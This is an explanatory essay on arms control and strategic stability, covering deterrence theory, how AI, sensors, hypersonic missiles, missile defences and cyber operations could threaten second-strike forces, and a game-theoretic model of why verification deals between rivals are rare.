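# Arms control for emerging technologies and its role in strategic stability

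## What arms control and strategic stability mean

In arms control, potential enemies agree to limit the numbers, types, deployment or use of their weapons. The best-known examples date from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, and on defences against those missiles. Those agreements served strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. Artificial intelligence (AI), hypersonic missiles, improved missile defences, anti-satellite weapons and cyber operations may now strengthen both incentives. Governments disagree about whether agreements can restrain these technologies and about how to define stability.

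### The aims of arms control

Arms control grew out of disappointment with disarmament. For a decade after 1945, the great powers exchanged plans for cutting or abolishing their weapons. The plans produced nothing tangible, mainly because the Soviet Union objected to the verification that Western governments thought essential (Larsen and Wirtz, *Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, 2009). Between 1958 and 1962, a group of mostly American and British scholars proposed a more modest approach. Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, set out its standard form in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They wanted arms control to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it came, and to lower the political and economic cost of preparing for it. Most analysts since then have considered preventing war the most important of these aims.

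The aims can conflict, so some ranking is necessary. Threatening cities takes fewer weapons than threatening hundreds of missile silos, so it saves money, but it would make a war far bloodier. Fewer weapons are also not always safer, and Larsen and Wirtz note that rivals might sensibly agree to increase some types of weapon if this made a confrontation less dangerous. Advocates of disarmament who see weapons as the main cause of war would find this hard to accept.

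Arms control rests on a claim that sounded odd in the 1950s, that enemies share interests even in the field where they seem most opposed. The political scientist Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, called this the fundamental postulate of arms control. Two states can both lose a war, in the sense that each would have preferred some other outcome to fighting, so both can gain by cooperating to avoid it. The early theorists concluded that rivals could limit their weapons without first settling their political quarrels. The historical record only partly supports this conclusion. Washington and Moscow signed major agreements in 1972, when the Cold War was far from over. But Jervis, writing as that conflict ended, attributed the much greater progress of the Gorbachev years less to ingenuity or technology than to political change inside the Soviet Union.

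### Deterrence, crises and arms races

A nuclear power deters attack by persuading rivals that any nuclear strike will bring devastating retaliation. This threat works only if enough weapons survive the strike, along with nuclear command and control (the people, sensors, communications and procedures a government uses to order or withhold the weapons' use). The ability to retaliate after a first strike is called a second-strike capability. Missiles on submarines and trucks help provide it because they are hard to find.

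When both rivals have this capability, neither can expect to gain by striking first. But each country is safer from a panicked attack if its enemy's weapons can survive, which means leaving its own people exposed to them. Supporters of arms control therefore distrust counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. They also distrust missile defences, because interceptors could catch the few missiles that escaped a counterforce attack.

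Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns the incentive to strike first during a confrontation. Schelling explained how it can fail between two governments that both want peace. If one side's missiles are vulnerable, that side may fire early for fear of losing them. Its rival knows this and so has a reason to fire even earlier. Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

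Jervis identified two quantities that drive this fear, the advantage of going first and the perceived likelihood of war. Let F be the loss a state expects if it strikes first, S the larger loss it expects if its rival does, and p the probability that the rival is about to attack. The expected loss is pS from waiting and F from striking, so a government that seeks only to minimise its expected loss strikes when p exceeds F/S. With F at 60 and S at 100, it strikes once it thinks an attack is more than 60 per cent likely. If the rival makes its forces harder to destroy, so that F rises to 95, the threshold rises to 95 per cent. Jervis also considered the value a state puts on continued peace, which the early theorists had left out. If a government expects slow defeat without a war, and counts that as a loss of 30, the 60 per cent threshold drops to about 43 per cent.

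Real governments do not decide this way. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, the nuclear-policy analyst Acton (2013) pointed out that Cold War models of this kind omitted emotion, bad advice and misperception, which nobody could quantify. He also thought a frightened state was more likely to use a few weapons, hoping to scare its enemy into backing down, than to attempt an all-out disarming strike.

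Arms race stability concerns the incentive to build more or better weapons in peacetime. Acton treats it as the same problem as crisis stability, but over a longer period. A state that fears for its forces can fire them within minutes, disperse them within hours, redeploy them within months or build more over several years. In October 1969 the Chinese defence minister, Lin Biao, put the country's nuclear forces on alert because he feared a Soviet attack. Acton argues that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan the summer before.

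The same weapons can make a crisis less dangerous and still feed an arms race. Suppose a state worries that its missiles in fixed silos would not survive an attack, so it builds two hundred more on trucks. In a crisis it can wait, because its rival could not find and destroy them all, and the rival has less to gain by shooting first. But in peacetime the rival sees two hundred new missiles, cannot be sure they are only for retaliation, and may well build more of its own. Acton thought that worries about whether its missiles would survive might be an important factor in China's build-up, but acknowledged that outsiders could not tell how much bureaucratic interests mattered.

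Critics have long objected that wars start over politics and that the vulnerability of missiles matters little by comparison. Acton replies that the theory never contradicted this. Its point is that once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, it is better that nobody feels pressed to shoot. That seems right, but it means arms control can do less than its admirers sometimes promise.

The historian Gavin (2026) points out in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that governments do not always want stability. In July 1961, the year *Strategy and Arms Control* appeared, Schelling advised President Kennedy to plan for limited nuclear strikes over Berlin as "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". The United States had promised to defend allies against larger conventional armies, and a perfectly stable nuclear balance might have made its nuclear threats on their behalf hard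 to believe. Jervis thought this danger was overstated, because any fighting between nuclear powers might escalate against both sides' wishes, and fear of this also deters. Still, a state that relies on nuclear threats to protect others has a motive to keep some of the instability that arms control aims to remove.

### A disputed term

In June 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to a shared definition of strategic stability. In a joint statement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990), they agreed to seek agreements that "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and strike an appropriate balance between offensive and defensive weapons. They also wanted fewer warheads on each missile, because a silo holding one missile with ten warheads is a tempting target. An attacker can destroy all ten with one or two of its own.

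In its narrow sense, strategic stability means crisis stability plus arms race stability. An analysis from the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, describes the 1990 text as the two countries' last joint definition. It blames both for departing from that definition, the United States with its missile defences and Russia with its heavy Sarmat missile.

Other uses are much wider. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary at the New START negotiations, said that some people mean the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers, and others a peaceful and harmonious international order. Russian texts use the term in more than one of these senses. *Stability by Any Other Name* (McDowell, 2025) traces it through a decade of official documents. Russia's 2010 military doctrine listed "attempts to destabilize the situation in individual states and regions" among the dangers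 facing the country. McDowell thinks this phrase probably refers to the "colour revolutions", the popular uprisings that weakened Russian influence in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. The doctrine also raises concerns that an American strategist would recognise: missile defence, weapons in space and precision conventional weapons.

China has also pressed for the wider meaning, although some Chinese scholars doubt that the concept applies at all to relations with a much stronger United States. According to China Daily's *全球战略稳定(quánqiú zhànlüè wěndìng):Global strategic stability* (2016), Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin declared in June 2016 that a concept centred on nuclear deterrence was out of date, and also demanded non-interference in other countries' politics. The two governments went into more detail in May 2025. Their *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian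 Federation* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, condemned the "highly destabilizing expansion" of alliances near the borders of other nuclear powers. It also invoked "equal and indivisible security", the principle that no state should make itself safer at another's expense.

Much of the 2025 statement nevertheless fits the narrow definition, because it concerns second-strike capability. Moscow and Beijing objected to Golden Dome, the American plan for a global missile defence, and described a scenario in which an attacker destroys most of a rival's missiles with precise conventional weapons and intercepts the rest. The main disagreement is over what else belongs on the agenda. The two governments also maintained that efforts to reduce nuclear risk cannot last while some participants encroach on the "core interests" of others. On that view, a limit on one weapon may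 have to wait for an agreement about alliances.

American usage is narrower but not entirely consistent. Acton found that the Obama administration's 2010 nuclear review mostly tied stability to first-strike incentives, yet also used the term to argue for a ban on nuclear tests. Troitskiy (2021) considers the concept so overextended that it is "virtually meaningless", and suggests that Washington and Moscow return to the original definition and find another term for wider concerns. A common vocabulary would at least show negotiators where they disagree, but it would not remove Russia's substantive objection to NATO's expansion.

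### Which technologies count

The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, gives a working definition of emerging technologies on its *Emerging Technology* page. The definition covers scientific and technical developments whose military use could transform warfare in unpredictable and possibly destabilising ways. NATO uses the label "emerging and disruptive technologies". Its *Innovation and technology* (2026) refers to nine priority areas, which NATO lists elsewhere as AI, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology and human enhancement, hypersonic systems, space, novel materials and manufacturing, energy and propulsion, and next-generation communications networks.

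NATO's list of emerging and disruptive technologies had seven entries in 2019. The alliance added materials and energy in 2022. In 2023 it added communications networks and dropped data, which by then was part of all its work. The list covers technologies the alliance wants to develop and protect to keep its military edge, and NATO did not draw it up to rank dangers to nuclear deterrence. Cyber operations and missile defence have no entries of their own, though both matter a great deal to stability.

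Five technologies come up most often in debates about nuclear risk:

- AI consists of computer systems that perform tasks such as recognising objects, analysing intelligence or recommending a course of action, and armed forces use it to find targets and plan operations.
- Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and manoeuvre within the atmosphere, so their paths are harder to predict than that of an ordinary ballistic missile.
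- Missile defences combine sensors with interceptors to track incoming missiles and destroy them before they arrive.
- Anti-satellite weapons destroy, damage or disable spacecraft, by collision, for example, or by jamming or lasers.
- Cyber operations penetrate or disrupt computers and networks in order to steal information, alter it or stop a system from working.

Several of these technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The same AI model can summarise medical records or intelligence reports, and a spacecraft that repairs satellites could also damage them. Missile defence is an older technology, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but better sensors and plans for interceptors in orbit have renewed debate about it.

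### Forms of agreement

A treaty binds its parties under international law, usually after national legislatures have approved it, and often contains detailed definitions and rules for inspection. A politically binding commitment is a public promise between states that has no legal force, and states can make or abandon it more quickly than a treaty. China and Russia pursue both for space. In their 2025 statement, they called for negotiations on a "legally binding instrument" against weapons in space and promoted a "political commitment" not to be the first to deploy them.

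Arms control can also be informal. In 1991 and 1992, Washington and Moscow announced parallel cuts in their shorter-range nuclear weapons without negotiating a treaty. Larsen and Wirtz count these cuts, called the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, among the best-known examples.

Confidence-building measures make states less likely to misread each other, but they do not limit weapons. They include hotlines, advance notices of missile tests, and the yearly exchange of planned force numbers that the two superpowers promised each other in 1990. A confidence-building measure is defined by its content, so it can be a treaty or a political promise. Modest measures sometimes lead to larger ones. Krepon (1998) points out that the superpowers first negotiated mandatory on-site inspection in the Stockholm accord of 1986, which covered large military exercises, not nuclear arms.

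Researchers at King's College London's *Arms Control* project argue that cyber operations and AI are hard to fit into the traditional two-party treaty. They propose starting from the purposes of arms control and trading limits on different kinds of capability, such as a limit on one side's defences for a limit on the other's missiles.

The United States and Russia have had no binding limits on their strategic nuclear arsenals since New START expired in February 2026 (Averre, 2026, *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*). The American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen in November. In December, the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported that Washington was still not negotiating with either Moscow or Beijing.

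## Finding how a technology weakens nuclear deterrence

Negotiators need to know how a technology threatens a country's ability to retaliate before they choose between a treaty, a political promise and a hotline. A limit on the wrong feature would not remove the threat. For example, a ban on missiles above a certain speed would leave a country just as exposed to a slow, stealthy cruise missile that its radars cannot detect.

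New technology can weaken a second-strike capability in four main ways. Better sensors and data analysis can help an attacker find missiles on trucks or submarines. Missile defences can stop the few weapons that survive a first strike. Fast or manoeuvring missiles can arrive with little warning and hide where they are heading. Non-nuclear attacks can disable satellites or networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

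### The arithmetic of retaliation

Let N be the number of nuclear weapons a country has, k the share that an enemy destroys in a first strike, and d the share of the survivors that the enemy's defences intercept. The number that reach their targets, R, is:

R = N(1 − k)(1 − d)

Suppose a country has 300 weapons and its enemy has no defences. If the enemy's first strike destroys 90 per cent of them, 30 remain. If it destroys 97 per cent, 9 remain. Destroying those 21 extra weapons reduces the possible retaliation by 70 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for an arsenal of 1,500 and adds defences that stop half the surviving weapons.

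| Weapons before the attack | Share destroyed | Survivors | Weapons that get through if defences stop half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90% | 30 | 15 |
| 300 | 97% | 9 | 4 or 5 |
| 1,500 | 90% | 150 | 75 |
| 1,500 | 97% | 45 | 22 or 23 |

Nobody knows how many weapons a government needs to deter an attack, and even four or five could kill millions of people. Suppose a government believes it needs 20. If it has 300 weapons, an attacker without defences can leave it with too few by destroying a little over 93 per cent of them. If it has 1,500, the attacker has to destroy almost 99 per cent. An improvement in sensors that barely worries Russia or the United States may therefore alarm Britain or North Korea.

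Defences widen this gap further because a fixed number of interceptors can stop a larger share of a small arsenal. A defence that can stop 20 warheads would let through 10 of the smaller arsenal's warheads if 30 survived, and none if 9 survived. It would let through 130 of the larger arsenal's warheads if 150 survived, and 25 if 45 survived.

The formula gives the average number of surviving weapons, which can mislead when weapons share a weakness, as they often do. If each of 300 weapons independently has a 90 per cent chance of being lost, between 20 and 40 will nearly always survive, and the chance that none survives is negligible. But if a single cyberattack could block every launch order, and had a 90 per cent chance of working, there would be a 90 per cent chance of no retaliation and a 10 per cent chance of retaliation with all 300 weapons. The average is 30 in both cases. Submarines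 pose a smaller version of the same problem, because sinking one destroys all its missiles.

The attacker does not know k or d in advance either. Nobody can rehearse a simultaneous strike on hundreds of silos, trucks and submarines, and an attacker who expects 9 survivors has to allow for 60. Stansfield Turner, a former director of the CIA, said in 1983 that he did not believe any Soviet leader could be confident enough to start such an attack. Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025) recall his remark in *Deterring or Spiralling?*, a report from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS). According to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a paper published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, optimists go further and argue that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect.

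The attacker's doubts make war less likely, but they reassure the other side less. A government that might lose 97 per cent of its weapons has to plan for a successful attack, so it may build more weapons or prepare to fire them sooner.

### Finding silos and trucks

Countries protect their nuclear weapons by building many of them, putting them in reinforced silos, and hiding or moving them. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Lieber and Press, Belfer Center, 2017) argued that all three methods were losing their value because arsenals had shrunk since the Cold War, accurate missiles threatened silos, and better sensors threatened hidden weapons.

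Their clearest evidence is the estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. The chance rose because submarines could fix their own position more precisely and missiles had better guidance. If each shot is independent, an attacker would need about 25 of the 1985 warheads to have a 90 per cent chance of destroying one silo, but only one of the 2017 warheads. A second 2017 warhead would raise the chance to 99 per cent, so firing two at each of 200 silos would leave about two silos intact. These estimates rest on unclassified models and assume that everything else in the attack goes to plan, but the trend is hard to dispute.

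The main problem in attacking truck-mounted missiles is finding them. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty locating Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press point out that the United States has since acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and that it processes the data much faster. Ellison and colleagues add that swarms of small satellites could gather over an area and follow a launcher once one has spotted it. AI helps because the sensors produce far more images than human analysts can examine.

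A sighting of a mobile missile launcher soon goes out of date. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away after half an hour, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile. The attacker has to keep watching the launcher or correct the missile's course in flight, and do this for nearly every launcher at once.

The defender can also make the search harder. If it sets out three convincing decoys for every real launcher, the attacker needs four times as many warheads to cover them all. Ellison and colleagues report that NATO's science organisation found that image-recognition systems could sometimes mistake tanks for cars, and that basic camouflage sometimes fooled advanced infrared sensors. A defender might also slip mislabelled pictures into the attacker's training data so that its software overlooks a moving launcher. Image recognition has improved since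 those tests, although camouflage can change too.

Lieber and Press suggest that further nuclear cuts could be destabilising, because a treaty that cuts only nuclear weapons shortens the attacker's list of targets while conventional missiles, sensors and cyber weapons go on improving. In the formula, a cut from 1,500 weapons to 300 reduces the number that survive a strike that destroys 97 per cent of them from 45 to 9. The arithmetic is sound, but it does not count against an agreement that also restrains whatever is raising k.

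### Finding submarines

Submarines greatly affect these sums. Suppose 40 of a country's 300 weapons are at sea and the enemy cannot find them. If a first strike destroys 97 per cent of the other 260, about 48 weapons survive, compared with 9 if all 300 had been exposed to the strike. For countries with good submarines, whether a technology erodes deterrence therefore depends mostly on whether it helps an enemy find submarines at sea.

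Missile submarines have been vulnerable before. Lieber and Press note that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during periods of the Cold War. *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 Australian National University study that looked ahead to the 2050s, warned in its subtitle that the task of countering detection "may be insuperable". In September 2025, City St George's, a London university, published an article arguing that AI, drone ships and new sensors would leave submarines few places to hide. It described satellite radar that picks up faint ripples and temperature differences on the surface, and magnetometers, which measure the slight disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field.

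Coy (2025), in a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined quantum magnetometers, which could be much more sensitive than existing ones to the magnetic disturbance a submarine causes. That disturbance falls with the cube of the distance, so a sensor ten times more sensitive can detect a submarine only about 2.2 times farther away. The sensor would also have to distinguish the submarine from natural variations in the magnetic field, and a navy would still have a vast area to search.

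In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that the only combination that improves detection is AI processing of signals from passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's noise without emitting any sound. He considered this gain incremental and thought it "highly unlikely" that a threat to missile submarines would emerge in the coming decades. In Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), Bruce Jones and David Victor similarly concluded that the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent for now.

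A navy could send out hundreds of underwater drones to listen for submarines, but seawater makes it difficult to communicate with them over long distances. In November 2026, Jones said in O'Connor's (2026) *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* that physics limits the range, speed and volume of their communications. American efforts have also been slow, and the navy's large Orca drone is about five years late. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China could easily take the lead in fielding new undersea technology, because it has fewer industrial constraints and will accept less polished systems. He expected the US Navy to have the most difficulty in confined waters such as the Taiwan Strait. Missile submarines in the open ocean are much harder to find.

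In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues instead that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, also consider whether AI could do this the most important question about AI and global security. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, they argued that AI could not give any country total dominance as long as its rivals kept a secure second strike.

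On the evidence from 2025 and 2026, submarines that are hard to find now will probably stay that way for some time. Forecasts that this will last for decades deserve some caution, because AI is improving quickly and might help invent sensors that nobody has yet considered. But better software cannot change how quickly a magnetic signal fades with distance. Sanchez also examined only submarine forces that can already survive, so the finding does not apply to a navy with noisy submarines or a country that keeps its missiles on land. Lieber and Press themselves accept that the most powerful countries should still be able to protect their weapons, but they expect weaker countries with small arsenals to struggle.

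### Intercepting a weakened retaliation

Missile defences are often less useful against the full attack they are supposed to stop than against retaliation by a rival that has already been struck. The imaginary defence described earlier, which can stop 20 warheads, would stop fewer than 7 per cent of them if a rival fired all 300 of its weapons. If a first strike had left the rival with only 30 weapons, the same defence would stop two-thirds of them. Russia and China base their objection to Golden Dome on this difference.

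The effect of interceptors also depends on what they protect. Interceptors around cities reduce the damage from retaliation, which raises d for the other side. Those around missile silos preserve more of the owner's weapons, which lowers k and makes the owner's retaliation more certain. A country that defends only its silos gives its rival less reason to worry, provided the rival can tell that the interceptors cannot also protect cities.

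How well defences would work is uncertain, particularly against hypersonic glide vehicles, which separate from a rocket and then manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere. According to Ellison and colleagues, American manufacturers say their planned interceptor will be able to hit gliders in mid-flight, but sceptics say the technology is far from proven and that tracking several gliders at once would be much harder than tracking one. Frank Peterkin, a Pentagon official, thought the main difficulty was connecting scattered satellites, commanders and interceptors quickly enough to respond.

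A missile defence can weaken deterrence even if it does not work. A government that overestimates its defence may think it can fight a nuclear war with acceptable losses, and Ellison and colleagues warn that millions of unprotected people would die as a result. Rivals cannot safely assume that the defence will fail, so they may add warheads and decoys, or send submarines closer to the enemy's coast, where interceptors have less time to react. Some also build gliders for this reason, which can shorten the warning time of the side that built the defence.

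### Less warning and uncertain targets

Hypersonic gliders differ from long-range ballistic missiles mainly in that they fly lower and can turn. Despite the name, their speed is not new, since long-range ballistic missiles already travel at more than twenty times the speed of sound.

Ground-based radar detects lower-flying weapons later because the horizon blocks it. A warhead at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres comes into view about 3,700 kilometres away, while a glider at 40 kilometres comes into view only about 700 kilometres away. At ten times the speed of sound, the glider covers those 700 kilometres in roughly four minutes.

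Satellites may detect a glider much earlier than ground radar does. Ellison and colleagues suggest that gliders could evade or weaken the first alert from space, but they also cite modelling by Cameron Tracy and David Wright, which found that existing satellites can detect hypersonic missiles and could probably track gliders through most of their flight. If so, a country with good satellites loses some of its radar confirmation but still learns of the launch, while a country that depends on ground radar loses much more of its warning.

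Because a glider can turn, a government watching one may not know whether it is heading for an airfield or the capital, or whether its warhead is nuclear. If leaders fear the missile is meant for them, they may conclude they have only minutes to order retaliation.

Warning time affects retaliation through k. Suppose 100 of a country's 300 weapons are on aircraft and trucks that need fifteen minutes to leave their bases. If warning time falls from twenty minutes to ten, the country loses those 100 weapons. Missiles in silos survive only if the government launches them before the attack lands, so countries that rely on silos have a strong reason to decide fast. Submarines at sea need no warning to survive, so a country with a reliable submarine force can wait before deciding, even if its rival has hypersonic missiles.

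Some slower weapons also shorten warning time. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, lists stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones alongside hypersonic weapons. All three leave less time to respond to a first strike, and the paper describes how this can tempt governments to automate retaliation.

### Attacks on shared satellites and networks

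Armed forces often use the same equipment for nuclear and conventional operations. A satellite that detects nuclear missile launches can also detect conventional ones, and a single network may carry orders to both kinds of force. Analysts call this overlap entanglement. A 2017 study from the Carnegie Endowment also applied the term to missiles that can carry either type of warhead, and to nuclear and conventional forces that share bases or support.

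*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) explains how an attack on systems used for both nuclear and conventional missions could lead to a nuclear war that neither side wanted. For example, in a conventional war between the United States and China over Taiwan, China might disable an American early-warning satellite because it helps American defences intercept Chinese conventional missiles. Washington could not be sure of the motive, and might conclude that China was preparing a nuclear strike. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning".

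He also described a "damage-limitation window". Even if Washington does not expect an immediate nuclear attack, it may worry that it is losing the satellites it would need to limit the damage from one, and may escalate while it still has them. Both dangers add to ordinary crisis instability. American attacks on Chinese or Russian systems could create the same pressures in Beijing or Moscow.

This can happen even when no nuclear weapon is at risk. R may be as high as it was before the war, and a treaty limiting warheads would not address the problem.

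Disruption of early-warning systems may not be a sign of a coming first strike. As Ellison and colleagues note in their report, the same systems help to manage conventional forces, so an enemy might attack them to win a conventional war. Their claim that there is "little reason" to read the disruption any other way therefore seems too strong. However, the victim has to guess the attacker's purpose, which the attacker may think is obvious.

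Cyber operations are even harder to interpret, because an intruder who is only reading messages may look much like one who is preparing to block them. It is less clear whether such an intruder could disable a nuclear force, since the most sensitive systems are usually cut off from outside networks. Ellison and colleagues note that breaking into one may take years and require an insider. They cite an American campaign against North Korea's missile tests, which appears to have combined sabotaged parts with electronic interference. They still expect cyber operations to play only a supporting role in any first strike.

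AI could reduce or increase the risks of entanglement. Ellison and colleagues describe an experimental American system called Agatha, whose developers say it can tell military satellites from commercial ones by small differences in behaviour. An attacker could use such a tool to blind its enemy's early-warning network, while a more cautious government could use it to avoid hitting that network by mistake.

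Scholars have worried about this kind of escalation since at least 1991, when Barry Posen published *Inadvertent Escalation*, which the Atlantic Council (2021) ranks among the most important works on the subject. No war has tested the theory. In *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) considered a conflict between nuclear-armed great powers unlikely but not unimaginable. Entanglement might even discourage attacks on satellites, if the attacker fears its enemy's response. This protection would be fragile because it works only if the attacker knows which satellites have a nuclear role.

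### What experts fear most

Evidence about nuclear war is scarce, so Ellison and colleagues supplemented their own analysis with a survey of 25 specialists in strategic stability, deterrence and disarmament from Europe, North America, South Asia, East Asia and South Africa. Each expert scored how much five technologies affect stability through eight military tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of experts who gave a score of 4 or 5.

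| Task | Hypersonic weapons | Cyber | Directed energy | Space | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First strike on nuclear forces | 68 | 24 | 14 | 62 | 24 |
| Surprise attack without a crisis | 56 | 14 | 9 | 47 | 19 |
| Disrupting targeting and analysis | 16 | 52 | 5 | 81 | 66 |
| Deception | 4 | 52 | 19 | 38 | 52 |
| Disrupting communications | 24 | 81 | 38 | 85 | 42 |
| Delegating launch authority | 0 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 42 |
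| Concealing weapons | 4 | 19 | 19 | 42 | 28 |
| Protecting weapons | 20 | 23 | 33 | 47 | 19 |

Few respondents worried about directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and microwave beams. Hypersonic weapons scored highly for attack but for almost nothing else. Concern about space was broader, ranking first for disrupting both communications and analysis and a close second for a first strike. AI scored highest for interfering with an enemy's targeting and analysis. Only 24 per cent thought AI had a large impact on a first strike, which does not fit easily with the fear that it will soon expose every hidden missile.

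The survey is so small that the differences between some scores mean little. The percentages for hypersonic weapons are consistent with 25 answers, and those for the other four technologies with 21, so some experts probably did not score every technology. If those counts are right, the 68 per cent for hypersonic weapons in a first strike represents 17 of 25 people, the 62 per cent for space represents 13 of 21, and one different answer would change a result by four or five percentage points.

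The experts' scores also measure only the size of an effect, not its direction. The 47 per cent who gave space a high score for protecting weapons may have meant that it would be a benefit. Missile defence was not scored separately, because the survey treated it as one way of protecting weapons. The results are therefore a poor guide to how much defences worry people.

Some of the fear may have little to do with actual weapons. Ellison and colleagues report that in several Chatham House sessions, senior American officials could not name any Chinese military AI programme behind their concerns about stability. Unfounded fears can still lead a government to build weapons or raise its alert level, so they matter to arms control. They may also be easier to remove than a real capability, for example by exchanging information.

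### Technologies that may help

The same technologies can make deterrence more secure. *Out of the Loop Again* suggests that AI could make early-warning systems more accurate. If these systems missed fewer attacks, an enemy could not count on surprise. Fewer false alarms would also help, as an incident on 26 September 1983 shows. A Soviet system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be false. How much a government should rely on AI for such warnings is a separate question.

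Large numbers of satellites can make warning and communications harder to disrupt. An enemy can blind a country that depends on four satellites by destroying them, but if the country has two hundred that can do the same job, losing four changes little and the enemy has less to gain by attacking. Ellison and colleagues list such redundancy among the main defensive benefits of space technology. AI-assisted sonar may also help a missile submarine hear and avoid the vessels hunting it.

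Whether a technology weakens deterrence depends largely on who has it and what else they have. A satellite network that tracks missiles in flight gives its owner better warning, but it also guides interceptors, and some of the same sensors may be able to follow trucks on the ground. A rival with a small land-based arsenal may see little value in the owner feeling more secure.

A secure arsenal may in turn make a government more careful with new technology. Horowitz (2026) argued in the *Texas National Security Review* that nuclear powers are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways if they are confident that they can retaliate. Those that doubt they could have more reason to accept systems that could escalate a conflict at machine speed. If he is right, better submarines or communications that are harder to disrupt could reduce the risks from AI without any agreement on AI.

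## Judging whether rivals can both gain from an agreement

A country cannot always secure its arsenal on its own. Submarines are expensive, and more of them will not stop a rival from building interceptors or breaking into computer networks. When the danger comes from what the other side builds, an agreement may cost less than an arms race. But such agreements are rare, even where both governments would spend less and face less risk.

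### Why rivals seldom agree

Arming is puzzling for the same reason as war, because two states could in principle negotiate the outcome that an arms race would produce and save the money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion and asked why states so seldom agree to limit it.

The usual explanation for why rivals don't agree to limit arms is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete. Unlike a leader's resolve, factories and missile bases can be inspected, so a government that wants to prove its compliance can let inspectors in. With enough access, neither side would have to trust the other. But inspectors who check a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

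Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that might monitor it. In each round, the monitoring state either proposes a settlement of their disputes or takes some costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up. The other state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to try to build a new weapon in secret. A successful attempt would let it demand better terms, so without an agreement it tries. Under an agreement it gets better terms now in return for restraint, and loses them if the monitoring state detects an attempt. Cheating does not pay if:

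δ[λ + m(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here k is the cost of an attempt, λ is the chance that it succeeds in a given round, and m is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the two sides save by avoiding arming and conflict, and G is what the new weapon would be worth to the cheat, compared with being punished. The discount factor δ, which is below one, reflects that these consequences come a round later. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, because either a finished weapon or a detected attempt ends the agreement. The right side is the expected gain. A very valuable weapon therefore requires very good monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

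Coe and Vaynman add a security requirement, because the monitoring state may also be tempted to break the agreement. What it learns could improve its prospects so much that it would rather attack, or build weapons to exploit the weaknesses it has found, than keep the agreement. It cannot credibly promise not to, so the other state limits its access. An agreement is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough monitoring to deter cheating. In an online appendix, they show that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

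If monitoring revealed only whether each state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, each state would know at once if the other cheated and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. Neither side would risk anything by signing, and both would save the cost of arming.

### A worked example

To see how the two requirements interact, suppose a treaty would save each side 10. Compared with keeping the treaty, a side that cheats gains 20 if its rival misses the violation and loses 20 if its rival catches it. If p is the probability of detection, the expected gain from cheating is 20(1 − p) − 20p, or 20 − 40p, which is negative only when p is greater than one half.

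Suppose also that all detection comes from inspections, and that every ten percentage points of detection exposes secrets worth 1.5 to the inspected side. Detection of just over 50 per cent then exposes secrets worth about 7.5, which leaves each side a net gain of about 2.5, so a deal is possible. If every ten points instead exposes secrets worth 2.5, the same level of detection exposes secrets worth about 12.5, more than the treaty saves. The two sides could then tolerate inspections only up to 40 per cent detection, which is too low to deter cheating.

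New technology can change any of these numbers. Each row of the table after the first changes only one of them.

| Change | Detection needed | Value of secrets exposed | Net gain for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| AI extracts more from inspection data, so ten points of detection cost 2.5 | 50% | 12.5 | −2.5 |
| The weapon is more decisive, so undetected cheating gains 60 | 75% | 11.25 | −1.25 |
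| A cheat can deploy the weapon before its rival responds, so being caught costs only 5 | 80% | 12 | −2 |
| The arms race is more expensive, so the treaty saves 15 | 50% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
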